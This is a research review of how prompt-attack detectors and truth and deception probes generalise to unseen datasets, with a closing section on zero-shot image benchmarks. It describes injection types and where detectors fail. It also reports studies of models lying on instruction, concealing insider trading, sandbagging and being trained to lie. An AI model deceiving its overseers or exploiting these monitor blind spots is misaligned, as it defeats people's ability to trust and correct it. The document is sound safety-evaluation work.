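In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity trained probes on about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. About 47% of the prompts are malicious, including direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, indirect injections and attempts to make a model reveal a password. The harmless prompts include Enron emails and ordinary chatbot questions. For the main experiment, Fomin ran each prompt through Llama-3.1-8B, saved the last layer's activations at the end of the user's message, and fitted a logistic regression to them.

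| What the test withholds | AUC |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of the prompts | 0.996 |
| One dataset at a time | 0.912 |
| One category at a time | about 0.884 |

Only the last row is a held-out-label split. The middle row is a split by source.

Part of the drop probably comes from how Fomin calculated the 0.912. Each withheld dataset has its own classifier, and the AUC pools their scores, which may not be on the same scale. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the withheld dataset. But some classifiers also ranked prompts badly within a single dataset. The AUC was 0.655 on BIPIA, a collection of indirect injections.

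Withholding a whole category mattered most for harmful requests, as the accuracies show.

| Category | One dataset withheld | Whole category withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Indirect injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Harmless prompts | 94.2% | 90.5% |

The harmful requests come from two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, whose prompts produce similar activations, so withholding only one leaves similar prompts in the training data. Training on some of the jailbreak and injection datasets seems to have improved accuracy on the others much less. Accuracy on LLMail, a set of injected emails, rose by 9.9 points when Fomin also withheld the other injection datasets.

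Datasets in the same category also gave very different results when withheld one at a time. The probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but 42.8% of HarmBench. It caught 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent, where the attack is in a tool's response, but classified only 63.1% of BIPIA correctly. Category names, like family names in malware tests, are therefore a rough guide to what will differ from a classifier's training data.

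Fomin repeated the comparison with three other language models.

| Language model | AUC, random folds | AUC, one dataset withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The two Qwen probes scored slightly better than the Llama probe on random folds but much worse on new datasets. The probe on the smaller Qwen model caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

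### Recognising the source

Of the 17 datasets Fomin had after merging two similar ones, six are entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. A feature that identifies one of these 11 datasets also gives the label of every prompt in it. For example, every prompt in Mosscap, a collection of password attacks, comes with the same system message, which contains a secret password. A probe could learn to flag that message whatever the user asks. The probe classified 99.5% of Mosscap's own test set correctly when Mosscap was in the training data, and 79.4% of the dataset when it was not.

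A program using this shortcut would be right on about 90% of the whole collection, without any information about what the prompts ask for, if it recognised the source of every prompt and always gave the more common label in that source. It would be right on every prompt in the 11 single-class datasets and on about 95% of BIPIA, which is nearly all malicious.

The source datasets are easy to recognise. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets each prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. This classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. With the raw activations that the main probe used, accuracy was 89.1%.

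These results show that the shortcut was available, but the probe may not have relied on it. Mixed-class datasets provide a better test, because knowing which dataset a prompt came from doesn't determine its label. The gap persisted on the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, averaging 12.5 points and ranging from 3.4 to 22.2. On jayavibhav, a half-malicious dataset named after its creator, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test set and 69.1% with the dataset withheld. On SafeGuard, another mixed dataset, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

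Something other than the source's overall label must therefore contribute. The malicious prompts within a mixed dataset may share a style that other collections lack. The datasets may also define "malicious" differently, since their makers had different attacks in mind. In that case, even a classifier that had learned one dataset's definition perfectly would make some errors on a withheld dataset that used another.

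Some overlap remained even with a dataset withheld. Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact duplicates in another dataset. Removing these duplicates would probably have made the gap a little larger.

### Features that depend on one dataset

To find out which features depended on particular datasets, Fomin compared the weights of the classifiers. Let *w* be a feature's weight when every dataset is in training, and *w*(−*i*) its weight when dataset *i* is withheld. The feature's coefficient retention is the smallest ratio over all the datasets:

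*r* = min over *i* of *w*(−*i*) / *w*.

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier. Its weight is 1.9 without the first dataset, 1.8 without the second and 0.1 without the third. The ratios are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.05, so its retention is 0.05. Nearly all of its weight depends on the third dataset. If the weight changes sign when a dataset is missing, the ratio is negative.

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights in each classifier, 14 were shortcuts in the Llama classifier and 22 in the Gemma one. Six of the 14 were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so they would have looked like good signs of an attack in a simpler check. The count depends heavily on the cut-off, and for the Llama classifier it would be 7 at 0.3 and 28 at 0.7.

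A feature that detects a real kind of attack can also have low retention. If only one dataset contains that kind of attack, the feature will lose its weight when that dataset is left out, even if it would work on new examples from elsewhere. Six of the Llama shortcuts depended on Mosscap, which supplies nearly all of the password attacks. Some of these six may detect password attacks in general, but the score can't distinguish them from features that detect Mosscap's fixed system message.

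The most important check was to remove all 14 shortcuts and test again. If they caused the gap, performance on withheld datasets should have improved, but the average AUC on the mixed-class datasets barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.866. AUC rose by 2.8 points on one dataset and fell by 2.4 on another. Fomin suggests that other features carry the same information and made up for the missing ones, and does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap.

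Fomin also tried seven ways to improve performance on withheld datasets. The first six used Llama and the last used Gemma.

| Attempted fix | Change with one dataset withheld (points) |
|---|---|
| Train against a second network that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give each prompt a weight inversely proportional to its dataset's size | −1.0 |
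| Use the square root of the size instead | −0.5 |
| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Set the 22 Gemma shortcuts to zero | +0.7 |

None of them came close to closing the gap, although Fomin did not search exhaustively for the best settings. While the average changes were small, removing the 16 directions improved accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points and reduced it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions changed the overall result by only 0.02 points on average.

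Fomin's explanation is that the directions in the activations that represent a prompt's source partly overlap with those that represent whether it is an attack, so a fix that deletes information about the source also deletes some information about the attack. For instance, an attack inside a tool's response necessarily has a different format from an ordinary question, and that format both identifies the dataset and helps make the attack possible. The results are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

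### Harmless prompts with the wording of harmful ones

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, investigated more directly what such probes detect. They trained each probe on one malicious dataset and one harmless one. Accuracy was above 98% on test prompts from the same two datasets but often fell sharply on new datasets. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B trained with the malicious set BeaverTailsEval detected 41.7% of the prompts in AdvBench and 29.0% of those in HarmBench. When the malicious training set was ForbiddenQuestions, the probe detected 15.2% and 7.5%.

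Fomin's probe used the same language model. After training on 16 other datasets, it caught far more of AdvBench (90.8%). The wider range of training sources probably helped, although the methods also differ in other ways. The improvement on HarmBench was much smaller.

Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to make the malicious prompts harmless while keeping their grammar, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten prompts, depending on the model and dataset. For some of the models and datasets, the researchers also had GPT-4o change the phrasing of the harmless versions, and the probes then flagged at most about 17%. The probes therefore depended more on how a request was phrased than on what it asked for.

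Individual words also affected classification. The false-positive rate was between 40% and 80% on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

Little in the training data required the probes to learn anything better. If the malicious set is full of short "how to" questions and the harmless set contains few, a classifier can separate them by phrasing alone. A naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases was at least 95% accurate on most pairs of datasets. Word-relation classifiers had a similar problem when their training data lacked false pairs that they could reject only by comparing the two words. For a prompt classifier, the equivalent of those pairs would be harmless training prompts that look like attacks.

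When Wang and colleagues asked the language models themselves whether a prompt was safe, the models identified at least 96.5% of the malicious prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench and almost never flagged a harmless one. These well-known datasets may have been in the models' pretraining data, but the contrast with the probes' results suggests that the probes failed to use information the models had.

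### New attacks in familiar documents

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, had reported much better results when they tested probes on attack types absent from training. Their system, TaskTracker, looks for indirect prompt injections in a document. It records the language model's activations after the user's request alone, and again after the request and the document together. It subtracts the first set from the second and gives the difference to a linear classifier. The idea is that an instruction hidden in the document, unlike ordinary text, changes what the model is about to do.

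The injected instructions in the training data were harmless, such as trivia questions and general writing tasks. The test used programming tasks, harmful questions and jailbreaks. The AUC was at least 0.99 for all six language models, using the best layer of each.

*When Benchmarks Lie* objects that TaskTracker withheld attack types but trained and tested within the same datasets. This is partly right, since many test documents came from a separate part of SQuAD, the reading-comprehension dataset that supplied the training paragraphs. But other test documents came from HotPotQA, which was not used in training, and the test set's injected instructions also came from new datasets. SQuAD and HotPotQA both use Wikipedia text, though, so the harmless text in the test set was similar in kind to the training text.

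TaskTracker's data also have an advantage over Fomin's, because Abdelnabi and colleagues made the clean and attacked examples from the same collections of paragraphs. Recognising a document's source therefore gives no clue to the label. They also checked whether the classifier was simply detecting questions. In one test, the clean documents contained the same questions as the attacked ones, but as a natural part of the text. A probe on an early layer of the model had an AUC of 0.577, and one on a later layer had 0.997.

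Performance fell when the documents changed more. On about 13,000 private examples, including emails, code, other languages and very long texts, one version of the classifier had an AUC of 0.934, compared with 0.996 on the main test. Retraining on similar data raised the AUC to 0.989. The private set also had subtler attacks, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the documents alone.

Narendra used a stricter design, withholding one source of attacks and one source of harmless text for each test and training on all the others. Six sources of direct attacks and four of harmless text give 24 tests. A single classifier scores both classes in each test, so the AUC doesn't mix scores from different classifiers as Fomin's pooled figure does. Narendra also admitted a source only if at most 5% of its prompts shared a run of 13 words with the other sources of its class, and at most 5% had a close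 paraphrase in them.

Under this design, probes on the activations of four guard models were on average 16.4 points more accurate than the guards' own verdicts. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they were trained on other attacks of the same broad kind, while Narendra used the guards as released. It still shows that a probe can be useful on sources it was not trained on.

Detecting an attack can be even harder when it appears in a place withheld from training. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) tests probes on agents that operate a computer, using three kinds of injection: visual, in a web page's underlying structure, and in a tool's output. When one kind was withheld entirely, the AUC was 0.752 for tool output, 0.592 for page structure and 0.512 for visual injections. The visual result was no better than chance, and came from probes trained only on text. The samples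 were small and the margins of error wide. When the training data included visual injections and only a particular wording and position were withheld, the probes detected the new versions with an average AUC of 0.992.

### Released detectors on new benchmarks

Developers have begun to use these tests on their own products. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, evaluated their detector on 16 public benchmarks, both on random folds and with each benchmark withheld in turn. On random folds, its F1 was between 98.5% and 98.7%, although a program that flagged every prompt would score 84.4% on the same data. In the withheld-benchmark runs, the detector scored well below its average for the other benchmarks on a role-playing dataset.

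Customers choosing among released detectors usually cannot retrain them, so they have to test them on data unlike the training data. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, cites Fomin's results and tests 15 detectors this way, using BIPIA and tool outputs from two simulated environments for AI agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench. The table shows the share of injections that five of the detectors caught on each benchmark, with thresholds set separately for each benchmark to give a 1% false-positive rate.

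| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

The best detector on BIPIA was among the worst on AgentDojo. Across all 15 detectors, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Rankings by false-positive rate were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the two agent environments.

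PIGuard's published training data include 1,116 examples from BIPIA. The attacks in Liu's BIPIA test were not among them, but came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of document. PIGuard's 95.1% is therefore closer to a random-split score than to a score on a new dataset.

PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks that Liu inserted into the τ-bench outputs, but as short prompts. At the tool-output stage, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the injections that used those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those that used the other nine. Nine attacks are too few for a precise comparison, but there is no sign that training on an attack's text helped PIGuard detect it in a new setting. Liu found no attacks from any of the three benchmarks in the Horizon-Labs training data that could be checked. Horizon-Labs had been trained on instructions hidden in documents and tool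 responses, and it did best in both agent environments.

Liu reset the threshold for every benchmark, which a company may not do in practice. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set each detector's threshold only once, using a dataset of direct injections and a false-positive rate of about 1%. Across several sets of attacks, the three released detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks.

A detector with a large gap between datasets can still outperform the alternatives on some attacks. Fomin withheld each dataset in turn from the Llama probe's training and compared the probe with two released guards, LlamaGuard and Prompt Guard 2, at equal false-positive rates. At a rate of 3%, LlamaGuard caught 97.4% of harmful requests and the probe 63.9%, but the probe caught 60.4% of indirect injections and LlamaGuard 27.4%. At 0.4%, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections and the probe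 20.5%. The better choice therefore depends on which attacks a company expects and how many false alarms it can accept.

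## Truth and deception probes tested on unseen kinds of statement

A language model can state a falsehood as confidently as a fact, and asking it whether the statement was true doesn't reliably expose the error. Researchers therefore look for evidence in the model's activations, using probes like the ones that detect malicious prompts. A truth probe estimates whether a statement is true, while a deception probe estimates whether the model is trying to mislead someone, even if its answer looks normal.

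Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* that developers may need to catch kinds of deception for which they have no realistic examples. A probe that works only on the kinds in its training data is therefore of limited use. But true and false training statements often differ in ways other than truth. For example, "Paris is in France" is true, but it is also very likely text. A probe that detected likely text, or the wording and topics that go with true statements in one dataset, could still do well on a random split.

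### One topic withheld

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 statements on six topics, about half of them true. For five topics, they filled in sentences from tables of facts. They made "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" false by replacing the number with one from another row. For the sixth topic, ChatGPT wrote scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

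They trained a classifier on a language model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning which names and numbers go together within a topic. The classifier was a small neural network, which can represent more complicated patterns than a linear probe. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) repeated the test with a larger language model. The table gives each model's accuracy on each withheld topic, using the layer with the best average for that model. Guessing would score about 50%.

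| Withheld topic | OPT-6.7b (Azaria and Mitchell) | LLaMA-2-7b (Azaria and Mitchell) | LLaMA-30b (Levinstein and Herrmann) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.3% | 92.2% | 88.2% |
| Inventions | 72.7% | 89.4% | 83.1% |
| Chemical elements | 62.0% | 69.4% | 79.2% |
| Animals | 60.6% | 77.7% | 72.8% |
| Companies | 81.2% | 86.6% | 76.6% |
| Scientific facts | 68.2% | 82.5% | 82.1% |
| Average | 71.0% | 83.0% | 80.3% |

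The LLaMA-30b figures slightly overstate the classifiers' performance, because Levinstein and Herrmann kept the best of ten classifiers for each topic. Their training data also included a separate set of statements about capitals, which overlaps with the set about cities.

On OPT, the classifier was 86.4% accurate on its own training data, about 15 points higher than on withheld topics. Some of that difference came from memorising individual examples. When Azaria and Mitchell shuffled the labels at random, leaving nothing else to learn, training accuracy was still 62.5%. But the classifier had also learned something that worked on new topics, where an identical classifier using vectors from the smaller model BERT averaged only 54.3%.

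Accuracy was lower on 245 statements that OPT had written itself, at 60.3% with the same layer and 63.6% with the best layer. It rose to 71.3% when the researchers used some of the new statements to choose a higher threshold. They suspect the truth of these freer statements was less clear-cut. For example, human judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although it is true in winter.

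### Negated statements

Withholding a topic changes what the statements are about, but most still have the same simple form, without the word "not". Levinstein and Herrmann therefore negated some of the statements about science and companies. "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and its label changed from true to false.

Some classifiers trained only on affirmative statements about other topics. Others had an easier test, because their training data also included the affirmative version of every test statement and negated statements from the other topic. These classifiers had trained on "The earth orbits the sun" with the label "true" before judging its negation.

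| Test statements | Trained on other topics, affirmative only | Also trained on the affirmative versions and other negations |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, affirmative | 82.1% | In training |
| Scientific facts, negated | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Companies, affirmative | 76.6% | In training |
| Companies, negated | 46.0% | 62.9% |

These figures are for one layer. Across three layers, classifiers trained only on affirmative statements scored below 50% in five of six results. A classifier could therefore pass the topic test and still do worse than guessing on negations.

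The classifiers had probably learned a mixture of features, some of which reversed under negation. If they had ignored the word "not", every correct answer on an affirmative statement would have become an error on its negation, and accuracy on the negated facts would have been about 18% instead of 37%.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, a method that Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed in 2022. It trains a probe without any true or false labels, using pairs that consist of a statement and its negation. If *p*⁺ is the probe's output for the statement and *p*⁻ its output for the negation, training minimises the average of

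(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term pushes the two outputs to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. But a probe that outputs 1 for every statement without "not" and 0 for every statement with it gets a loss of zero. This probe misclassifies half the statements if half of them are true.

The probes found almost exactly this solution. At the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for affirmative statements and 0.035 for negated ones, and accuracy was 55.2%. Burns and colleagues had rescaled the activations to hide which statement in a pair was the negation, but the same rescaling did not work on this data.

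Training on more negations would probably fix this failure. Levinstein and Herrmann object more broadly that researchers can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and that such statements tend to be widely believed and easy to look up. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would get the same scores on this kind of data as a probe for "true". The two probes would differ on claims that few people believe or nobody has settled, which is where a truth probe would be most useful.

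### Likely text and true text

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) built datasets that could separate truth from likelihood. Most of the datasets use a single template for every statement, producing statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" or "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They trained linear probes on one or two of these datasets and tested the probes on the others, using LLaMA-2 models of three sizes.

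For affirmative statements about cities, the correlation between truth and the probability the largest model assigned to the text was 0.85. For negated statements, it was −0.63. For Spanish translations, the correlations were 0.95 for affirmative statements and −0.89 for negated ones. The correlation turns negative because the model tends to favour false completions of negated statements. For example, it is most likely to continue "The city of Paris is not in" with "France". A probe that detects likely text would therefore do well on the affirmative statements and worse than chance on their negations.

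Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to distinguish likely from unlikely text, using ordinary text that made no factual claim and ended in either the most likely word or the hundredth most likely. The probe accurately separated true from false affirmative statements about translations, but it did worse than chance on datasets where likely statements tend to be false. Probes trained on true and false statements generalised better, so they must detect something besides likelihood.

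Probes generalised better when the training data also included the opposites of the original statements. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated city statements did better on negated translations than one trained only on the affirmative statements, even though the topic was new. In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations, which differ in both topic and form.

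The researchers also tested whether the models used the directions the probes found. They moved the activations for false translations along a probe's direction and measured how far the model's output shifted towards "true". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the output favoured "true" as strongly for false statements as for true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a probe trained by logistic regression on city statements and their negations scored 0.33. A simpler probe, which uses the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, scored 0.85, although the two had similar accuracy on translations.

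This is some evidence that the simpler probe had found a direction the model uses. But a probe trained the same way on the likely and unlikely text scored 0.70, even though it was poor at identifying truth in general. Likely translations are nearly always true, so moving the activations towards "likely" could have the same effect as moving them towards "true".

### Separate directions for truth and polarity

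*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explained the negation failures by proposing that models represent truth along two directions. One separates true from false statements of every kind. The other also separates them, but reverses with the statement's polarity (whether it is affirmative or negated).

Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. If **g** is the general direction and **d** the one that depends on polarity, the part of the activations that concerns truth is roughly

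*t***g** + *tp***d**.

True and false affirmative statements then differ along **g** + **d**, while true and false negated statements differ along **g** − **d**. A difference-of-averages probe trained only on affirmative statements points along **g** + **d**. On negated statements, the gap between its average scores for true and false is proportional to

(**g** + **d**) · (**g** − **d**) = |**g**|² − |**d**|².

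If **g** is longer than **d**, the probe still tends to rank true statements higher. If they are equally long, it does no better than chance, and if **d** is longer, it tends to rank false statements higher.

Marks and Tegmark had seen all three cases inside one model. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the direction separating true from false city statements was opposite for affirmative and negated statements. The two directions were then at right angles, and aligned in later layers. The formula also explains why adding negations to the training data helps. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, **d** cancels out of the averages, leaving only **g**.

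A classifier built on the two directions distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. Bürger and colleagues then tested it on 52 scenarios from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), more realistic cases in which a language model lies after some preliminary context. These differed greatly from the training data, which consisted only of simple statements on a limited number of topics. An early summary of *Truth is Universal* reports 95% accuracy on the scenarios, give or take 2 points, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search. Later conference slides give the classifier's accuracy as 93.8%.

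Even so, **g** may not be general. A reader of the summary asked whether **g** could be a combination of narrower features, such as one that matches truth in English and reverses in French. Such a feature would look like a general truth feature in English data, just as **g** + **d** does in affirmative data. Bürger replied that the researchers couldn't rule this out, because nobody can test every possible change.

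Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* that truth directions carried over well between short conversations that end on a lie, but poorly to longer formats.

### Probes for deception

A model may say something false because its training data was wrong, so recent studies try to detect deception rather than falsehood. Deception probes, too, can pass a topic split by using a shortcut. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on honest and false answers to 12 questions in one of three subjects (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two. The AUC was 1.0 in every test. But every prompt for a lie began with the same invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest prompt was a short, direct question. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template, and suggests a stricter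 test that trains on one format of deception.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research changed much more than the topic between training and testing. Their training examples came in pairs. In one, the user told Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and in the other, a dishonest person. The researchers inserted the same true statement as the model's answer in both, and used the activations from all but its last few words. The wording of the answer therefore could not separate the two classes, and the training data contained no actual deception.

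The probe was tested on answers that Llama wrote in four situations. In the first, it played a character with a reason to lie. In the second and third, it played a stock trader who had used insider information, first writing a report to its manager and then answering a direct question about the trade. In the fourth, its instructions told it to sandbag by giving wrong answers to questions about dangerous science.

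| Situation | Honest answers | Deceptive answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing a character | 84 | 203 | 0.964 |
| Insider trading: report | 669 | 336 | 0.999 |
| Insider trading: direct question | 24 | 630 | 0.974 |
| Sandbagging | 511 | 420 | 0.983 |

The AUCs are high given how much these situations differ from the training pairs. But they exclude answers the researchers classed as ambiguous, including 324 of the 1,329 trading reports, and the AUC for the direct question was calculated with only 24 honest answers.

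With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive answers. But it also flagged many of the honest answers in the same situations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think it partly detects whether a situation is related to deception. In one example, an employee honestly admits to having exaggerated their role in a project, and the confession scored higher than almost any ordinary response. Recall and the false-positive rate on ordinary chat would not reveal this problem.

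Recall also depended heavily on the layer. Two layers later, it was almost zero in both insider trading tests, although the probe could still separate honest from deceptive answers reasonably well. Developers who had no examples of insider trading would find it hard to tell which layer to use.

Changing the training data changed which situations the probe handled well. A probe trained on the character-playing answers separated new examples of the same kind perfectly. It did slightly better than the original probe on trading reports but much worse on sandbagging. The researchers suggest that the original probe did better on sandbagging because both its training pairs and the sandbagging instructions told the model to deceive. If so, sandbagging was a less novel test for the original probe than it seems.

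GPT-4o did about as well as the probe by reading the transcripts. The deception was fairly blatant, and Llama often described it in its written reasoning, so these tests don't show whether a probe would catch deception that a reader would miss.

### Lying on instruction and lying after training

In all of these situations, the deception came from a prompt. A recent study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested models that researchers had trained to lie. This is difficult because a model trained to give false answers may come to represent them as true, and a lie detector would then be right not to flag them. The researchers therefore checked the models' written reasoning for evidence of a belief that contradicted their answers, and thirteen models passed this check.

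The comparison covered four detectors: two activation probes (one of them Apollo's), a detector that used the probabilities the model gave to words, and a monitor that read the model's reasoning. On prompted lies, tested in 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four did better on more capable models. On the 13 models trained to lie, both probes and the probability-based detector did much worse.

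The reasoning monitor is not listed among the detectors whose performance dropped sharply, but the test favoured it because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief. A model that concealed its belief in its reasoning would be harder for the monitor to catch. *Did You Lie*, a post about the study, concludes that existing lie detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about when a model is lying, though they may be useful alongside other methods.

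Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues cite a similar contrast in earlier work. One team found that simple probes could detect bad behaviour in models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared, but another found the same probes ineffective on a model trained more realistically.

### Whether deception has a common structure

A probe may fail on a new kind of deception because it learned a shortcut, or because no single feature identifies every kind. People use the word "deception" for denying a crime, leaving out an important fact and deliberately failing a test, and a model may represent these differently. If so, no probe trained on some of these kinds could score perfectly on a withheld one.

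Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a single probe won't detect every type of deception. The best single probe they found improved the AUC by 0.032, whereas choosing a suitable probe for each type improved it by 0.108. Part of the larger gain comes from hindsight, because they matched the probes to the types after seeing the results. Tests on synthetic data suggested that a developer who knew the type in advance could get a similar gain. They recommend that organisations decide which types of deception worry them and train a probe for each.

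This advice helps with known kinds of deception, but a developer cannot choose a matching probe for a kind that nobody has anticipated. The same study offers some hope of transfer, because Natarajan and colleagues conclude that their training pairs capture an intention to deceive rather than particular content. The choice of honest and dishonest instructions in those pairs accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) describes their findings as showing that types of deception can have different representations, some of which overlap heavily.

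Truth probes face a more basic difficulty, because a model can deceive without saying anything false. Suppose someone asks whether a used car has ever been in an accident, and the seller replies that it passed its inspection last month. The reply can be true and still mislead. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some language models reliably deceive this way. A truth probe that works perfectly should classify the seller's reply as true. Missing the deception would not mean that the probe had memorised anything, because the test would have changed the label from "false" to "misleading".

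*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared probes trained on different types of lie. A probe that separates truth from polarity gave the clearest gains over logistic regression, but these were slight even on the dataset where it helped most, so negation was probably not the main obstacle. The paper also found that removing one direction after another from the activations weakened the signal of deception but did not eliminate it everywhere. Based on this, the paper suggests that the signal is partly spread over several directions.

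A low score on a withheld kind of statement doesn't show that the kinds have nothing in common. The probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negations even though, according to Bürger and colleagues, the activations contained a direction that worked for both. The training data did not favour that direction over others. To investigate a low score, researchers can train a probe on the withheld kind itself. If that probe also fails, the activations may not contain the necessary information in a form that a linear probe can use.

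If it succeeds, the next step is to train one probe on several kinds of deception together, but a good score on all of them would not prove that they share a feature. Suppose that a model represents denial, sandbagging and omission along three mutually perpendicular directions, **u**, **v** and **w**. A probe that points along **u** + **v** detects both denial and sandbagging, but it does not detect omission, because (**u** + **v**) · **w** = 0. Only a test on a kind of deception absent from the combined training data can distinguish a shared feature from a sum of separate ones.

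## Categories called unseen that the model had already met

Pretrained features or a shared collection of labelled data may have exposed a classifier to a withheld category. Researchers have found both problems in widely used benchmarks, and correcting them changed which methods looked best.

### Recognising animals from descriptions

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, set out to recognise kinds of animal for which they had no training photographs. They collected more than 30,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and described each kind with 85 attributes, such as "striped", "furry" or "lives in water". They took the descriptions from an older table of how strongly people associate each attribute with each animal. They used 40 kinds for training and 10 for testing.

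Their main method, direct attribute prediction, trains a separate classifier for each attribute on the 40 training animals. Given a new photograph *x*, each classifier estimates the probability that its attribute is present. The program then compares these estimates with the description of each test animal *c*, and chooses the animal with the highest score:

score(*c*) = product over *m* of *p*(*a*ₘ | *x*) / *p*(*a*ₘ),

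where *a*ₘ is the value that the description of *c* gives for attribute *m*. Dividing by *p*(*a*ₘ), the overall frequency of that value, gives more weight to evidence for rare attributes.

Suppose a program must choose between a zebra, which is striped and does not live in water, and a hippopotamus, which lives in water and is not striped. Suppose also that 20% of animals are striped and 30% live in water. For one photograph, the classifiers put the probability of stripes at 0.1 and of water at 0.7. The hippopotamus scores (0.9/0.8) × (0.7/0.3), or about 2.6, and the zebra scores (0.1/0.2) × (0.3/0.7), or about 0.2. The program therefore chooses "hippopotamus", even though it was not trained on any hippopotamuses.

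According to Gao (2016), whose lecture slides share the paper's title, the method was 40.5% accurate on the ten test animals, compared with 10% for guessing. A second method, which infers a photograph's attributes from the training animals it resembles, scored 27.8%. Ordinary classification, which needs labelled examples of every animal, reached 65.9%.

### Test animals among the pretraining classes

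The original method used hand-designed image features. By 2017, researchers usually took their features from a neural network such as ResNet, trained to sort photographs into 1,000 ImageNet classes. They kept the old division into training and test animals, but Xian, Schiele and Akata (2017) noticed in *Zero-Shot Learning* that six of the ten "unseen" animals were among those 1,000 classes: chimpanzee, giant panda, leopard, Persian cat, pig and hippopotamus.

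The attribute classifiers had received no photograph labelled "giant panda", but ResNet had, and its training had taught it to produce features that separate pandas from everything else. The remaining task was to match an existing cluster of feature vectors to the right description, which is much easier than recognising an unfamiliar animal.

Xian and colleagues found the same overlap in three other benchmarks. They made new splits in which no test class was among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and ran ten methods on the old and new splits with the same ResNet features. The table gives the methods' average accuracy.

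| Benchmark | Test classes also in ImageNet | Old split | Corrected split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals with Attributes (50 animals) | 6 of 10 | 69.8% | 53.6% |
| aPY (32 kinds of object) | 7 of 12 | 32.6% | 33.3% |
| SUN (717 kinds of scene) | 6 of 72 | 52.7% | 50.5% |
| CUB (200 kinds of bird) | 1 of 50 | 47.6% | 47.2% |

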